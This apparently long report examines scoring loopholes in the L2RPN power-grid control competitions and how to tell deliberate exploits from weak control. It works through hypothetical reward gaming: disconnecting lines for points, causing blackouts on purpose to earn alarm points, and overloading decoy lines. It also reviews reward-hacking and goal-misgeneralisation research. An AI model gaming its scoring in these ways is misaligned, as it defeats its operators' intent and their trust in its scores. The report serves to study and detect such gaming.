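Omnes and colleagues ran a second test that gives better evidence about what the controllers had learned. They switched the opponent off and ran the controllers through the 24 test scenarios of the robustness track. At each step they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines and checked whether any line would overload before the controller could respond. They combined the results into one measure that gives 95 per cent of the weight to the two worst of the ten disconnections.

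Rl_agent had the best results at all times of the week. For every attackable line, a disconnection was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agent than under the simple reconnection rule. Its preparation therefore covered every target, as a robust controller's should. Binbinchen and lujixiang did no better than the reconnection rule much of the time, although their competition scores were far higher. Omnes and colleagues believe these two relied mostly on repairing damage after an attack, which the test did not measure.

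Still, the test used the same ten lines as the opponent, so a controller that had learned to protect only those ten would have passed. A trained policy can also keep acting as it did in training after the opponent is removed, so rl_agent's good preparation doesn't show whether it would cope with an attacker that follows a different rule.

Van der Sar and colleagues found less favourable results on the 14-substation grid. Training against an opponent barely helped controllers under attack and greatly reduced their survival without attacks. The controllers may have had little useful experience to learn from, because attacks usually ended their runs early.

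*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) used a learned attacker instead of a fixed rule and compared training against different attackers. In one example, the controller from KAIST, the institute behind the WCCI 2020 winner, overloads a line after an attack and soon causes a blackout. The version trained against attacks spreads the load better and keeps the grid running. This supports the view that such training can teach useful control, but one example is little evidence of how widely the skill applies.

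Adapting to the opponent can be either a narrow skill or an exploit. The organisers invited participants to prepare for the known opponent, so a controller that keeps the ten lines safe is showing the skill they wanted, even if it would fail against other attacks. A controller that changes which line the opponent attacks, in a way that harms the grid, is exploiting the rule. The published scores don't separate the two, and neither Omnes and colleagues nor the competition organisers report a controller steering the attacks.

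### Points for an idle line

The 2019 score had another weakness that the organisers do not seem to have discussed. The example below is calculated from their published formula and is not a reported case.

Two parallel lines each carry 40 units of current. The weaker line has a limit of 50 and the stronger line has a limit of 200, so their loadings are 0.8 and 0.2. They score 0.36 and 0.96 points, for a total of 1.32. If the controller disconnects the weaker line, the stronger one carries all 80 units, so its loading rises to 0.4 and its score falls to 0.84. The disconnected line carries no current, so its margin is 1 and it scores a full point, which brings the total to 1.84.

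The gain depends on how the scoring program counts the disconnected line. If that line scored zero, the total would fall to 0.84 and the controller would lose points. The published formula sums over all lines, with no exception for disconnected ones. Grid2Op's version of the 2019 reward also calculates 1 − ρ² for every line, so a grid with no current anywhere would earn the maximum reward, equal to the number of lines, if the scenario could continue. The contest itself ran on pypownet, so Grid2Op's code doesn't show how the 2019 scoring program treated disconnected lines.

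The description at the top of the Grid2Op code gives a different reward formula from the one the code uses: the sum of squared margins, (1 − ρ)². Under that formula, disconnecting the line would still raise the total, from 0.68 to 1.36.

Another Grid2Op reward, `LinesCapacityReward`, averages the spare capacity of connected lines only, but disconnecting a line can still raise it. In the example, the reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because disconnecting the weaker line removes the lowest value from the average.

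| Measure | Both lines in service | Weaker line disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 formula | 1.32 | 1.84 |
| Sum of squared margins | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Average spare capacity of connected lines | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Highest loading | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Energy losses, relative to the first case | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the switch doubles the losses while raising the score by 39 per cent. The two parallel lines carry equal current at first, so they have equal resistance, and their losses are proportional to 40² + 40² before the switch and to 80² after it. One purpose of the 2019 score was to reduce losses, so the controller would be gaining points for doing the opposite of what the designers intended. Under the 2020 formula, the same switch would increase the cost.

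The switch also makes the connection less secure, because losing the stronger line then cuts the connection at once. With both lines in service, the same loss would leave the weaker line at ρ = 1.6, a serious overload that still gives the controller a few minutes to respond. The 2019 contest would not have penalised the added risk, because the organisers left out unexpected line failures and maintenance to keep the small grid manageable.

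Yet a good operator might disconnect the same line. If the total current is about to rise from 80 to 110, the weaker line will be overloaded, at 1.1. With that line disconnected, the stronger one will be at only 0.55. Disconnecting the line is sensible before a rise in demand but much harder to justify when demand is falling and no overload is likely, so an investigator would need the forecast as well as the action.

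It isn't known whether any competitor gained this way. Marot and colleagues report that most participants did not use line switching. Menardpr used only line switching, chosen by a search that took the most promising option at each stage, so its controller would be the obvious one to check. The organisers' oracle could also switch four of the lines, so some of the points in their estimate of the best possible score may come from idle lines.

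### Smaller gaps in the rules

In the 2019 example with 12,476 points over three days, a controller that forfeited one step's score for an illegal action would lose about 14 points. Under Grid2Op it loses only a chance to act. Grid2Op's version of the 2019 reward doesn't check for illegal actions, while `LinesCapacityReward` gives them the minimum reward. Illegal actions can't help a controller run the grid better or score higher than a passive one, so the missing penalty mostly allows carelessness.

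A controller could save a little money by stopping redispatch just before a scenario ends and leaving a line overloaded. A moderately overloaded line trips only on the fourth step of the overload, so an overload that begins in the last three steps has no consequences. In the hypothetical scenario used earlier to explain the 2020 scoring, redispatching 5 MWh costs €500 per step, and avoiding it for three steps would add less than 0.01 points.

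Running a line over its limit for three steps out of every four, all week, could be worth more. But the controller would need to relieve the line on time in every cycle, and a controller that can do that probably already has a cheap way to fix the overload. The published accounts of the contests describe neither tactic.

### Alarms, alerts, curtailment and batteries

The alarm rules of 2021 gave the strongest incentive to fail on purpose. Suppose a controller has survived three-quarters of the hypothetical scenario and raised an alarm for the right area 35 minutes ago. If it causes a blackout now, it scores 53 for cost and 100 for alarms, for a combined score of about 67. If it carries on, it scores about 86 for completing the scenario, or about −4 if it fails at the very end without another valid alarm. On these assumptions, carrying on gives a higher expected score only if the chance of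 finishing is above 79 per cent.

The threshold would be lower if the controller could still give a good warning later, and higher if it was likely to fail well before the end. In either case, a controller in difficulty could gain by causing a blackout on schedule, which it could do by switching off a load, since that ends the scenario immediately. No grid operator would want this, so it would clearly be an exploit.

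Marot and colleagues checked whether the two best controllers, xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, failed scenarios deliberately to improve their alarm scores. Each failed 8 of the 24 test scenarios, and the organisers did not notice either doing so on purpose. This is the most direct check on record, but it was easy to pass because neither design, as the organisers describe it, includes a way to choose when to black out. The winner raised alarms when its search found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. The organisers do not report the same check for the other entries.

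Both controllers benefited from accidental good timing. In two scenarios, their last alarms came close to the ideal time before the blackout, partly because they then had no attention budget left for another. Marot and colleagues think the controllers would probably have sent one if they could. Judged by score alone, the controllers would seem to have better foresight than they did.

A weak controller can also earn more alarm points than a strong one, because its failures are easier to predict. The organisers attached the same rule-based alarms to a do-nothing controller and an expert controller that simulates many actions, and ran both on 24 month-long scenarios. Neither controller completed any of the scenarios.

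| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, do-nothing | Valid alarms, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm if a line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
| Also simulate the loss of each attackable line | 21 | 13 |

If every valid alarm earns 60 points and every missed one loses 200, the alarm part under the second rule adds about 8 points to the do-nothing controller's combined score and takes about 18 from the expert's. The expert would need a cost score of at least 37 to match the do-nothing controller. The scoring therefore gave some advantage to controllers that failed in simple, predictable ways. The expert's lower alarm count results from its more complicated behaviour, and neither controller deliberately exploited the rule.

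The 2023 alerts may create a similar incentive. An alert is correct when the controller can't cope with an attack, so a controller that has raised one could make it correct by failing afterwards. It would lose cost points for the rest of the scenario, and cost had more than twice the weight of alerts. Whether failing could ever raise the total score depends on the detailed alert formula, and the incentive remains a conjecture.

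Batteries may offer a smaller gain. The 2022 cost function, as Serré and colleagues describe it, charges for the energy that passes through the batteries but has no term for the energy left in them at the end. A controller could finish the week with empty batteries and avoid the cost of recharging them, whereas a real operator would need them charged the next day. At the earlier example's price of €10 per MWh, leaving out 5 MWh of recharging saves only €50. It would also be hard to call this deliberate, because a controller that has no incentive to recharge may never learn to do it.

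Curtailment has no similarly clear loophole. The 2023 score directly penalised unnecessary curtailment, and the 2022 cost function counted curtailment as a cost. A controller might still curtail too much or too little because the scoring weights don't match a real operator's priorities, but that alone would reflect how the organisers valued renewable energy.

### Faults in the software

Some regularities come from programming errors. Grid2Op's *Releases* page lists several fixes that could affect a study of controller behaviour:

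- Version 1.9.1 corrected a fault in one interface for learning programs. It had sent curtailment values at 100 per cent of capacity for non-renewable generators when it should have sent "no curtailment".
- Version 1.9.2 corrected `AlertReward`, a training reward for alerts, because the program had not been resetting it. Information from one scenario could therefore have carried over into the next.
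- The same version corrected a fault with rewards that are not available in forecasts. A controller that chooses actions by their simulated reward depends on this part of the program.
- It also settled what happens when an action disconnects a generator, load or battery and changes its output or consumption at the same time. The result had depended on which power-flow solver the user chose. Disconnection now takes priority.
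- Version 1.10.0 corrected the stored order of actions and observations for the WCCI 2020 environment.

The last fault could be serious for anyone replaying an old controller, because a neural network often chooses an action by its number in a list. If the order of the list changes, action 57 may split a different substation than it did in training, and a competent controller can look reckless. Version 1.10.0 also came with a warning that the order of some automatically generated action lists might have changed.

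An earlier fault affected the opponent. According to the change log, Grid2Op used to continue the same random number sequence from one scenario to the next, so the number of steps a controller played in one scenario could change the attacks in the following one. The developers changed this so that setting the random seed once makes the starting point of each new scenario reproducible. They also fixed a fault in copying an environment together with its opponent. In older versions, two controllers being compared could face different attacks without the researcher noticing.

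Participants helped to find some of these problems. In August 2020, Benjamin Donnot, posting as BDonnot (2020), told them that the organisers were changing the competition's Grid2Op version because of reports on its public GitHub page. He warned that some unusual actions might not mean exactly the same thing in the new version. According to CodaLab, the update also made actions behave consistently across power-flow solvers. The organisers froze the software versions when the main phase began later that month, and said they would change them again only for a serious bug.

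There is no record of a competitor gaining points from any of these faults. The `AlertReward` error, for example, affected training, so it would most likely produce a controller that issues alerts oddly, which would be weak control caused by the software.

### The rule against changing the environment

The 2020 terms on CodaLab ban changing the environment. This covers programs that interfere with the simulation instead of playing it, for instance by raising the thermal limits or switching off the opponent.

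Other terms limited more ordinary ways to gain an advantage. Each team had to use a single account, which prevented it from collecting extra feedback on the validation scenarios. Any team that accepted a prize had to publish its code, so outsiders could look for tricks in the winning controllers. A jury examined the open submissions, mainly to judge their originality.

The rule usefully distinguishes tampering from exploiting, but it doesn't cover most of the regularities above. A controller that overloads a decoy, disconnects a line for extra points or gives up after a bad start changes only the state of the grid, using actions that the game allows. Under this rule, the organisers could have disqualified a program for altering the opponent's code, but not for exploiting the way the opponent chose its targets.

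## What does the recorded behaviour of past controllers show?

Most exploits that the rules make possible would use only permitted actions, so evidence of them would have to come from how controllers behaved. The organisers analysed the leading controllers of 2019 and 2020. Other researchers have since grouped thousands of failures, disturbed trained controllers to see how they react, and translated one controller into readable rules. None of this work set out to find exploits, but weak control and *score-seeking* are both worth testing as explanations of its results. Score-seeking here means choosing an action because it raises the score, whether or not it also helps the grid.

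### Three controllers from 2019

Marot and colleagues found that Smart Dispatcher, the expert system, acted far more often than the other leading entries. It kept trying to improve its score, and it switched back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded. The organisers suspected that its own actions caused some of the overloads.

Smart Dispatcher's frequent switching could reflect weak control or an attempt to earn points. A controller that judges each action by its immediate effect can easily reverse itself a few steps later. The 2019 competition also gave points for spare capacity at every step, so constant adjustment could raise the score. Smart Dispatcher was probably optimising its score, as the designers intended, but sometimes did so poorly. In one test scenario it scored −10.5 on the oracle scale, which is worse than doing nothing, while Geirina's controller scored 90.2.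 Frequent switching alone doesn't indicate weak control, since the oracle also switched often.

A researcher could check the organisers' suspicion by replaying the scenario with one switch removed. If the overload disappears, the switch caused it. The replay wouldn't show whether the overload was the aim, but Smart Dispatcher is an expert system, so the researcher should be able to find the reason for the switch in its code.

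LearningRL, by contrast, ended up acting on only two substations. Weak control would mean that it never learned to use the others, while score-seeking would mean that it kept to a few safe actions because one game over would wipe out a scenario's points. But the score also rewarded spare capacity, which two substations offer few ways to create. The team's training reward explains the behaviour better than either, because it strongly penalised overloads. The organisers thought relaxing this reward might have changed the behaviour.

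Geirina's controller did nothing while every line was below 80 per cent of its limit, and it usually acted early enough to prevent overloads. But the grid kept drifting away from its original arrangement, which the organisers thought might cause trouble in long scenarios. The controller may have lacked a rule for restoring that arrangement. Or the new arrangements may have scored more points, and since no contest scenario lasted longer than three days, any danger that arose later would not have lowered its score. The published analysis doesn't show which explanation is right, but a replay could help. If returning to the original arrangement would have left just as much spare capacity, the drift did not raise the score.

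The drifting controller was still the most reliable of the three on the month-long scenarios, although none of them completed scenario 37. The organisers took these scenarios from the training data they had given participants, so unfamiliar data is unlikely to explain the failures. The failures also suggest that the controllers had not simply memorised the training scenarios.

### The top three in 2020

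For the robustness track of NeurIPS 2020, Marot and colleagues counted how often the three best controllers rearranged substations over the 24 test scenarios.

| Controller | Rearrangements | Substations used | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | 299 | 18 | 6 |
| binbinchen | 173 | 20 | 5 |
| lujixiang | 296 | 16 | 15 |

Even rl_agent averaged only about 12 rearrangements per scenario. For all three controllers, more than 70 per cent of sequences were a single rearrangement, after which the controller went back to doing nothing. For binbinchen the share was above 80 per cent. More than a fifth of rl_agent's sequences were two or three rearrangements long. All three controllers often used substations 16, 23 and 28, which are hubs of the grid, but binbinchen also used four substations that the other two never used.

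Lujixiang's long sequences look the most suspicious. The longest lasted 15 steps, or 75 minutes, and some involved as many as seven substations. Perhaps each action relieved one line and overloaded another, so the controller had to keep correcting its own mistakes. Score-seeking could produce the same pattern, because the 2020 score did not penalise switching as long as the grid stayed up. A skilled controller might also need a long sequence for a hard problem. Distinguishing these explanations would require the line loadings after each step and a simulation of the alternatives, not just the counts.

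The counts also depend on survival, since a controller that lasts longer has more chances to act. The score doesn't seem to favour one style, because binbinchen and lujixiang behaved very differently but finished about two points apart.

A wide range of actions is no better as a sign of strategy, because it can come entirely from rules that people wrote. In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), the first of their two studies of Huawei's design, Lehna and co-authors also tried their improvements on a purely rule-based controller. Its performance rose by 27 per cent, its actions became more diverse, and it did about as well as the learned version over 30 random seeds.

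### A superhuman rescue and an ordinary failure

The most detailed account of a single run is of rl_agent in scenario dec12.1. At 6 a.m. on 11 December, the opponent disconnected line 26-30, a very-high-voltage line that supplied much of the demand in the top right of the grid. The power shifted to smaller lines nearby, overloading some and leaving others with little spare capacity, while demand kept rising until 10 a.m.

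Over those four hours, rl_agent took 20 actions across seven substations, including sequences of three to five combined actions. It dealt with new overloads as they appeared and was the only controller to survive the attack. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman, because human operators find combinations of more than three actions hard to study. They do not report asking a dispatcher to try the scenario, so they base the description on their judgement of what people can do.

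A little later the opponent attacked again and rl_agent lost the grid. The organisers say a human could most probably have solved this problem, but in the same paper they list dec12.1 as one of two scenarios that looked nearly impossible without voltage control or the option of cutting off some demand. They don't explain the difference. They may have meant that a human could have survived the last attack but not the whole week, or that a human could have succeeded with tools the contest did not offer.

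The controller's failure on the easier problem, after it had solved the hard one, need not have been deliberate. A problem that is easy for a dispatcher may be hard for a neural network. The action that would have saved the grid may also have been missing from rl_agent's shortlist, or ranked too low for the controller to simulate it.

Controllers had little to gain from failing deliberately, because the 2020 rules penalised every step remaining after a blackout and awarded no alarm points. A controller could more plausibly have sought a higher score by taking fewer precautions after an attack, since the opponent attacked only once in each 24-hour period. Omnes and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They found that rl_agent was the best prepared of the leading controllers at all times of the week, although they tested it with the opponent switched off.

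A researcher could use the saved run to narrow this down by simulating every permitted action after the last attack to see whether any would have helped, and by checking whether rl_agent had kept the grid less secure than it was before the six o'clock attack. The published account gives neither the result of such a search nor the time of the last attack.

### Almost 40,000 failures

In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) tested three controllers on 1,662 week-long scenarios from the 2022 environment. They ran each controller ten times on every scenario, with different random seeds, and collected 39,635 failures. The do-nothing controller failed in 99 per cent of its runs. The other two, Senior and TopoAgent, each failed in about 70 per cent. Senior is a learned controller that rearranges substations when a line reaches 95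 per cent of its limit. TopoAgent extends Senior and starts moving the grid towards stored target arrangements when a line reaches 85 per cent.

For each failure, Lehna and colleagues used 13 measures, such as the number of disconnected lines, to compare the start of the scenario with the last step before the grid failed. A clustering program then sorted the failures into five groups.

| Main feature of the group | Do-nothing | Senior | TopoAgent |
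|---|---|---|---|
| Many rearranged substations | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Many disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower demand | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Much higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The groups describe the state of the grid before a failure and don't identify the cause, so the first row doesn't show that the learned controllers caused their failures by rearranging the grid. The do-nothing controller never rearranges a substation, yet 1,573 of its failures are in that row. The row also has the longest median survival, at 496 steps. Learned controllers may survive the line losses that make a passive one fail, and so have more time to build up changes before they fail for another reason.

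Weak control would explain the pattern if the controllers had moved the grid into arrangements they could not recover from. The scoring rule may also have contributed, since it does not penalise leaving the original arrangement. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to restore the original arrangement before each failure and check whether the grid survived.

About a tenth of the failures provide no information about the controllers. In these 4,057 cases, the opponent disconnected the line between substations 21 and 22, which always ends the scenario. Only one generator, at substation 18, can then supply the local demand, and the lines from it overload and fail in a cascade within three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error. A study of suspicious failures on this grid should exclude these cases.

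Lehna and colleagues also trained a program to predict failures up to 25 minutes ahead. It distinguished failing runs from surviving ones 87 per cent of the time. Sixteen of its 30 most useful inputs measured how long particular lines had been overloaded, while the controller's identity ranked 17th. Most failures therefore had visible physical warning signs, but some could still have been deliberate, because a controller can make the grid fail on purpose by leaving lines overloaded.

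### Disturbing the grid

Other researchers have changed a trained controller's situation and watched how it responded. In 2021, *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* tested competition winners against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker's reward was the negative of the controller's, so it learned to disconnect the lines whose loss did the most damage. It could attack once every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the lines. The researchers had excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

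The table gives the average number of steps survived on the 36-substation grid, out of a maximum of 864.

| Attacker | KAIST's controller | Baidu's controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 864 |
| Random lines | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 35 | 7 |

Random attacks were enough to cut survival by around 90 per cent, even for Baidu's controller, which had won the robustness track. These attacks came every 50 steps, or about every four hours. Baidu's controller had trained for the contest, where the opponent attacked only once a day.

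KAIST's controller had won a contest with no opponent. It may have lacked the skill to handle attacks, or its training may have favoured behaviour that scored well in a contest that didn't reward preparing for them. Its collapse under attack is consistent with both explanations. Skill was at least part of the problem, because further training against the learned attacker raised the controller's survival under that attack from 46 steps to 333.

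The attacker also worked against controllers it had not trained against. After training against KAIST's controller, it cut the survival of another WCCI 2020 entry, the third-placed NANYANG-agent, from 451 steps to 98. It had apparently learned more about which lines are critical to the grid than about which mistakes KAIST's controller tends to make. KAIST's controller lasted only 18 steps in the same comparison, although it had done much better than the NANYANG-agent without attacks. A high score in a calm environment is therefore a poor guide to how a controller will perform in a harsher one.

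### Disturbing the measurements

An attacker can also give the controller false readings without changing the grid. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) did this in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, using a controller that estimates a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. Their program raised and then lowered each measurement slightly, one at a time, to measure how the controller's output changed. It then shifted all the measurements by small amounts in the directions that most distorted the controller's choice.

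| False readings | Average reward | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 17.9 |
| Random | 169 | 14.4 |
| Chosen to distort the action | 42 | 4.9 |

The reward fell by 79 per cent. However, even with correct readings the controller survived for only about an hour and a half on average, so it was already weak. Chen and colleagues also found that it gave its best actions nearly equal values, which made its choice easy to change. If a controller like this picks a different action after a small change in its situation, the reason may be a near-tie rather than anything deliberate.

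A newer study used a stronger controller. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, disturbed a controller similar to Senior on the 14-substation grid. They ran 35 scenarios of up to four weeks with three kinds of false reading:

- Random faults, such as a missing or incorrect measurement, lasted half an hour on average.
- Calculated errors of up to 10 per cent in every step made the controller's preferred action look worse.
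- A learned attacker chose when to interfere and could also replace readings with zero or a very large number.

The controller kept more than 90 per cent of its normal reward and survival time under the calculated errors, and also under random faults unless a new one appeared at every step. Under the learned attacker, both fell below 30 per cent of normal, although the attacker changed only about 53 actions in every 1,000 steps. The random faults changed up to 34 per 1,000 and did far less harm, so the harm depends heavily on which actions change and when. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the learned attacker could change individual readings by much more.

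Tjhay and colleagues show how to measure a controller's sensitivity, for example by counting changed actions or finding which readings most often lead to them. Their map of the grid marks the power lines and the load at substation 9 as weak points. These results identify the information a controller depends on but not its aim, because false readings would cause both a score-seeking controller and a merely unskilled one to make mistakes.

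### Translating a policy into rules

If a neural network's reasons are hard to infer from its behaviour, policy distillation can replace the network with a more readable model. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network on the 14-substation grid with 219 possible actions. They recorded its choices whenever a line exceeded 85 per cent of its limit, then fitted a decision tree to the recordings. The tree is a series of simple tests that ends in an action, with 100 possible endings.

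Most of the tests near the top of the tree check which busbar a piece of equipment is connected to. The results mainly lead to rearranging substation 8 or substation 3. In the top three levels, a single branch covers 89.6 per cent of the recorded samples and points to substation 8. Tests of other quantities, such as demand, come further down.

The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test cases and one of its top three in 99.9 per cent. The first figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because the network favoured a few actions so strongly that always choosing the same action might also have matched it often. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how often that would have matched.

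The tree then outperformed the network it had copied. In 100 new scenarios of up to three weeks, the tree survived 4,728 steps on average and completed 59 scenarios. The network averaged 3,884 steps and completed 37, while a controller that did nothing averaged 1,584 and completed 3. One likely reason is that the network was not fully trained and still chose some actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same situation.

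This improvement makes it harder to use the tree to explain the network. The two also rely on different information, since the network's choices depended mostly on line loading and the tree's mostly on busbar positions. The tree therefore shows one way to reach similar decisions, but not necessarily the way the network reached them.

The tree is much more informative when it is the controller under investigation. In one scenario it let a line rise above 120 per cent of its limit and still finished with a high reward. This was probably weak control, with the tree's tests too coarse for the situation. Its inputs describe only the grid and its waiting times, not the score, so it can't check whether an overload will reduce the score. But Grid2Op tolerates short overloads, and training could still have built a reward-earning habit into the network and passed it on to the tree. The rules therefore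 show what the tree responds to, but not why training produced that response.

### What a saved episode contains

Most of the replays suggested above need a full record of the run, and Grid2Op can save one automatically when it evaluates a controller. According to the Grid2Op source code, the files for each scenario include:

- the controller's actions, the observations and the rewards, including any additional rewards that the researcher asked for;
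- the changes made by the environment, the opponent's attacks and the lines lost in cascades;
- the environment's parameters and the time the controller took to decide;
- flags for illegal and ambiguous actions.

A researcher can reload the files and step through the scenario. Grid2Op's tutorial *4 StudyYourAgent.ipynb* shows how to study a controller from these files.

Grid2Viz is a web application that displays the same records. It has separate views for choosing a scenario, summarising the scenario, summarising a controller, studying the controller in detail and running simulations. The records must be in one folder per controller, with that controller's scenarios inside, which makes it convenient to compare several controllers on the same scenario. The organisers made the runs of the best 2020 controllers available through Grid2Viz.

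The list of saved files includes no record of the actions that a controller simulated and rejected, the values its network gave to the alternatives, its training reward, or the earlier versions its team discarded. Researchers can recover some of this if they can rerun the controller's code, but the training history may be lost.

If a controller overloaded a dispensable line as a decoy, its saved episode would record the rise in the line's loading, the opponent's attack on that line and the scenario continuing. It would not record whether the controller had simulated a harmless way to relieve the line and rejected it, or had never considered one.

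## What evidence would separate a deliberate exploit from weak control?

A saved episode can show that a controller overloaded a dispensable line without showing why. Different reasons would lead to different behaviour if the payoff, the grid or the forecast changed, so a researcher can learn more by changing one of these than by studying the original run again. AI safety researchers have developed several formal definitions and tests for this problem. They tried most of them on toy examples, such as a mouse looking for cheese, and some suit grid controllers better than others.

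### Four explanations for one action

There are at least four possible reasons why a controller might keep a decoy line heavily loaded:

- The controller lacks the skill to relieve the line, or no available action would relieve it.
- The controller has a habit. Loading the line went along with high reward in training, so the network now does it in similar situations without predicting the result.
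- The controller learned a goal that differs from the intended one, such as keeping that line the busiest on the grid. It pursues this goal skilfully whether or not the score benefits.
- The controller predicts that loading the line will raise the score, and loads it for that reason.

An exploit can come from a habit or an unintended goal, but it is goal-directed only if the agent chose it based on the predicted score. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

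| Explanation | The opponent starts ignoring line loading | The usual switch no longer loads the line | Forecasts wrongly show no gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill or options | No change | Leaves the line relieved if the new grid happens to do so | No change |
| Habit | No change without retraining | Repeats the switch, although it no longer works | No change |
| Different goal | No change | Finds another way to load the line | No change |
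| Predicted score | Stops, if it can find out | Finds another decoy that pays, or stops | Stops, although the decoy would still work |

Changing the payoff separates only the last explanation from the others. If the controller keeps behaving the same way, any of the first three explanations could be true, or the controller may not have detected the change. Changing the grid is a better way to tell a habit from a goal, because a controller with a goal should try another way to reach it.

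For the forecast test, a researcher could alter the reward that the simulate function predicts without changing the real score. This would work for an exploit that immediately affects the reward, such as disconnecting the weaker of two parallel lines for points. It wouldn't work for the decoy, because the forecasts leave out attacks and the controller would need its own model of the opponent.

A controller's behavior can also have more than one explanation. If a neural network proposes actions and a simulator chooses between them, the proposal might come from habit and the final choice from a prediction, so a researcher should test the two parts separately.

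### Reward hacking as a disagreement between two measures

The usual name for gaming a badly specified reward is *reward hacking*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which:

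J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A different policy scores higher under each function. One function is normally the true objective, and the other is a *proxy*, the measure that the designers use.

Their example is a cleaning robot that gets one point per room, although cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns two points and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns one point and is worth 3, so the points favor the less valuable choice. If the kitchen were worth 2, the points would be just as crude but would rank these two choices correctly. The 2019 competition score had a similar weakness, because it valued spare capacity equally on every line, however important the line was.

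Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including ones that choose at random, almost any pair of reward functions is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one function is constant. So a hackable competition score is not evidence about any particular controller.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different definition of reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the formal version. A proxy that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. For a grid, what counts as hacking therefore depends on the reference policy. A decoy strategy that keeps the grid running longer than doing nothing would not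 count if the reference were the do-nothing controller, but it might if the reference were a good expert system.

Neither definition involves motive. Even a do-nothing controller could benefit from the disagreement, as it could with the 2021 alarms. These definitions can help show that a strategy is an exploit, but not that it is goal-directed.

### What happens as controllers improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how reward hacking changes with a controller's ability. They wrote nine flawed rewards for an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control. They then trained networks of different sizes and compared their flawed and true rewards.

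Larger neural networks often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly above a certain network size. In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten journeys but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

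If a grid controller's suspicious action comes from lack of skill, it should become rarer as training improves, whereas an exploit may become more common, with the score rising while the grid does worse. But a habit that raises the score could also become more common with training, so the trend wouldn't show that the controller chose the action for its effect.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic policies automatically. They labelled 74 policies as acceptable or problematic and measured how far each one's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. A perfect detector would always rank a problematic policy above an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half the time. One detector did so 88.1 per cent of the time on the epidemic task but 57.1 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

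These were early baselines, but the approach has a deeper problem for L2RPN, where unusual behaviour may be a success.

### Goals or simple reactions

A controller's actions may be easier to explain by a goal than by a list of reactions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. A *device* responds to each situation according to fixed rules, while an *agent* acts to achieve a goal, perhaps imperfectly. If both descriptions start out equally likely, then:

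P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) ÷ [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons, each of which was a possible goal. In the table, a lower number means the description predicted the movements better.

| Movement | Agent | Device | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 37.48 | 18.01 | Device |
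| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 45.55 | 20.09 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 72.04 | 83.53 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 144.11 | 141.64 | Device, with 92% probability |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means its movements were about 940 times as likely under the agent description.

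In the most relevant case, the triangle took almost twice as long as necessary to reach a balloon, yet the test still classified it as an agent. A controller can pursue a goal badly, so evidence of weak control doesn't rule out an attempted exploit.

The result also depends on which goals the researcher considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. When the model allowed such switches, the agent description scored 30.30 and the device description 64.49, where lower is better. Without switches, the agent score rose to 92.14, which made the device description the better fit. A grid controller could look like a device for the same reason if the researcher left out its actual goal.

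### When a controller learns the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the same comparison to separate two kinds of failure in a new environment. A policy has a *capability failure* if it no longer does anything sensible. It shows *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning it has kept its skill and uses it for the wrong goal, if it earns little reward but its actions still fit the agent description better than the device description.

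Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the trained player generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end, apparently having learned to go right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which players trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

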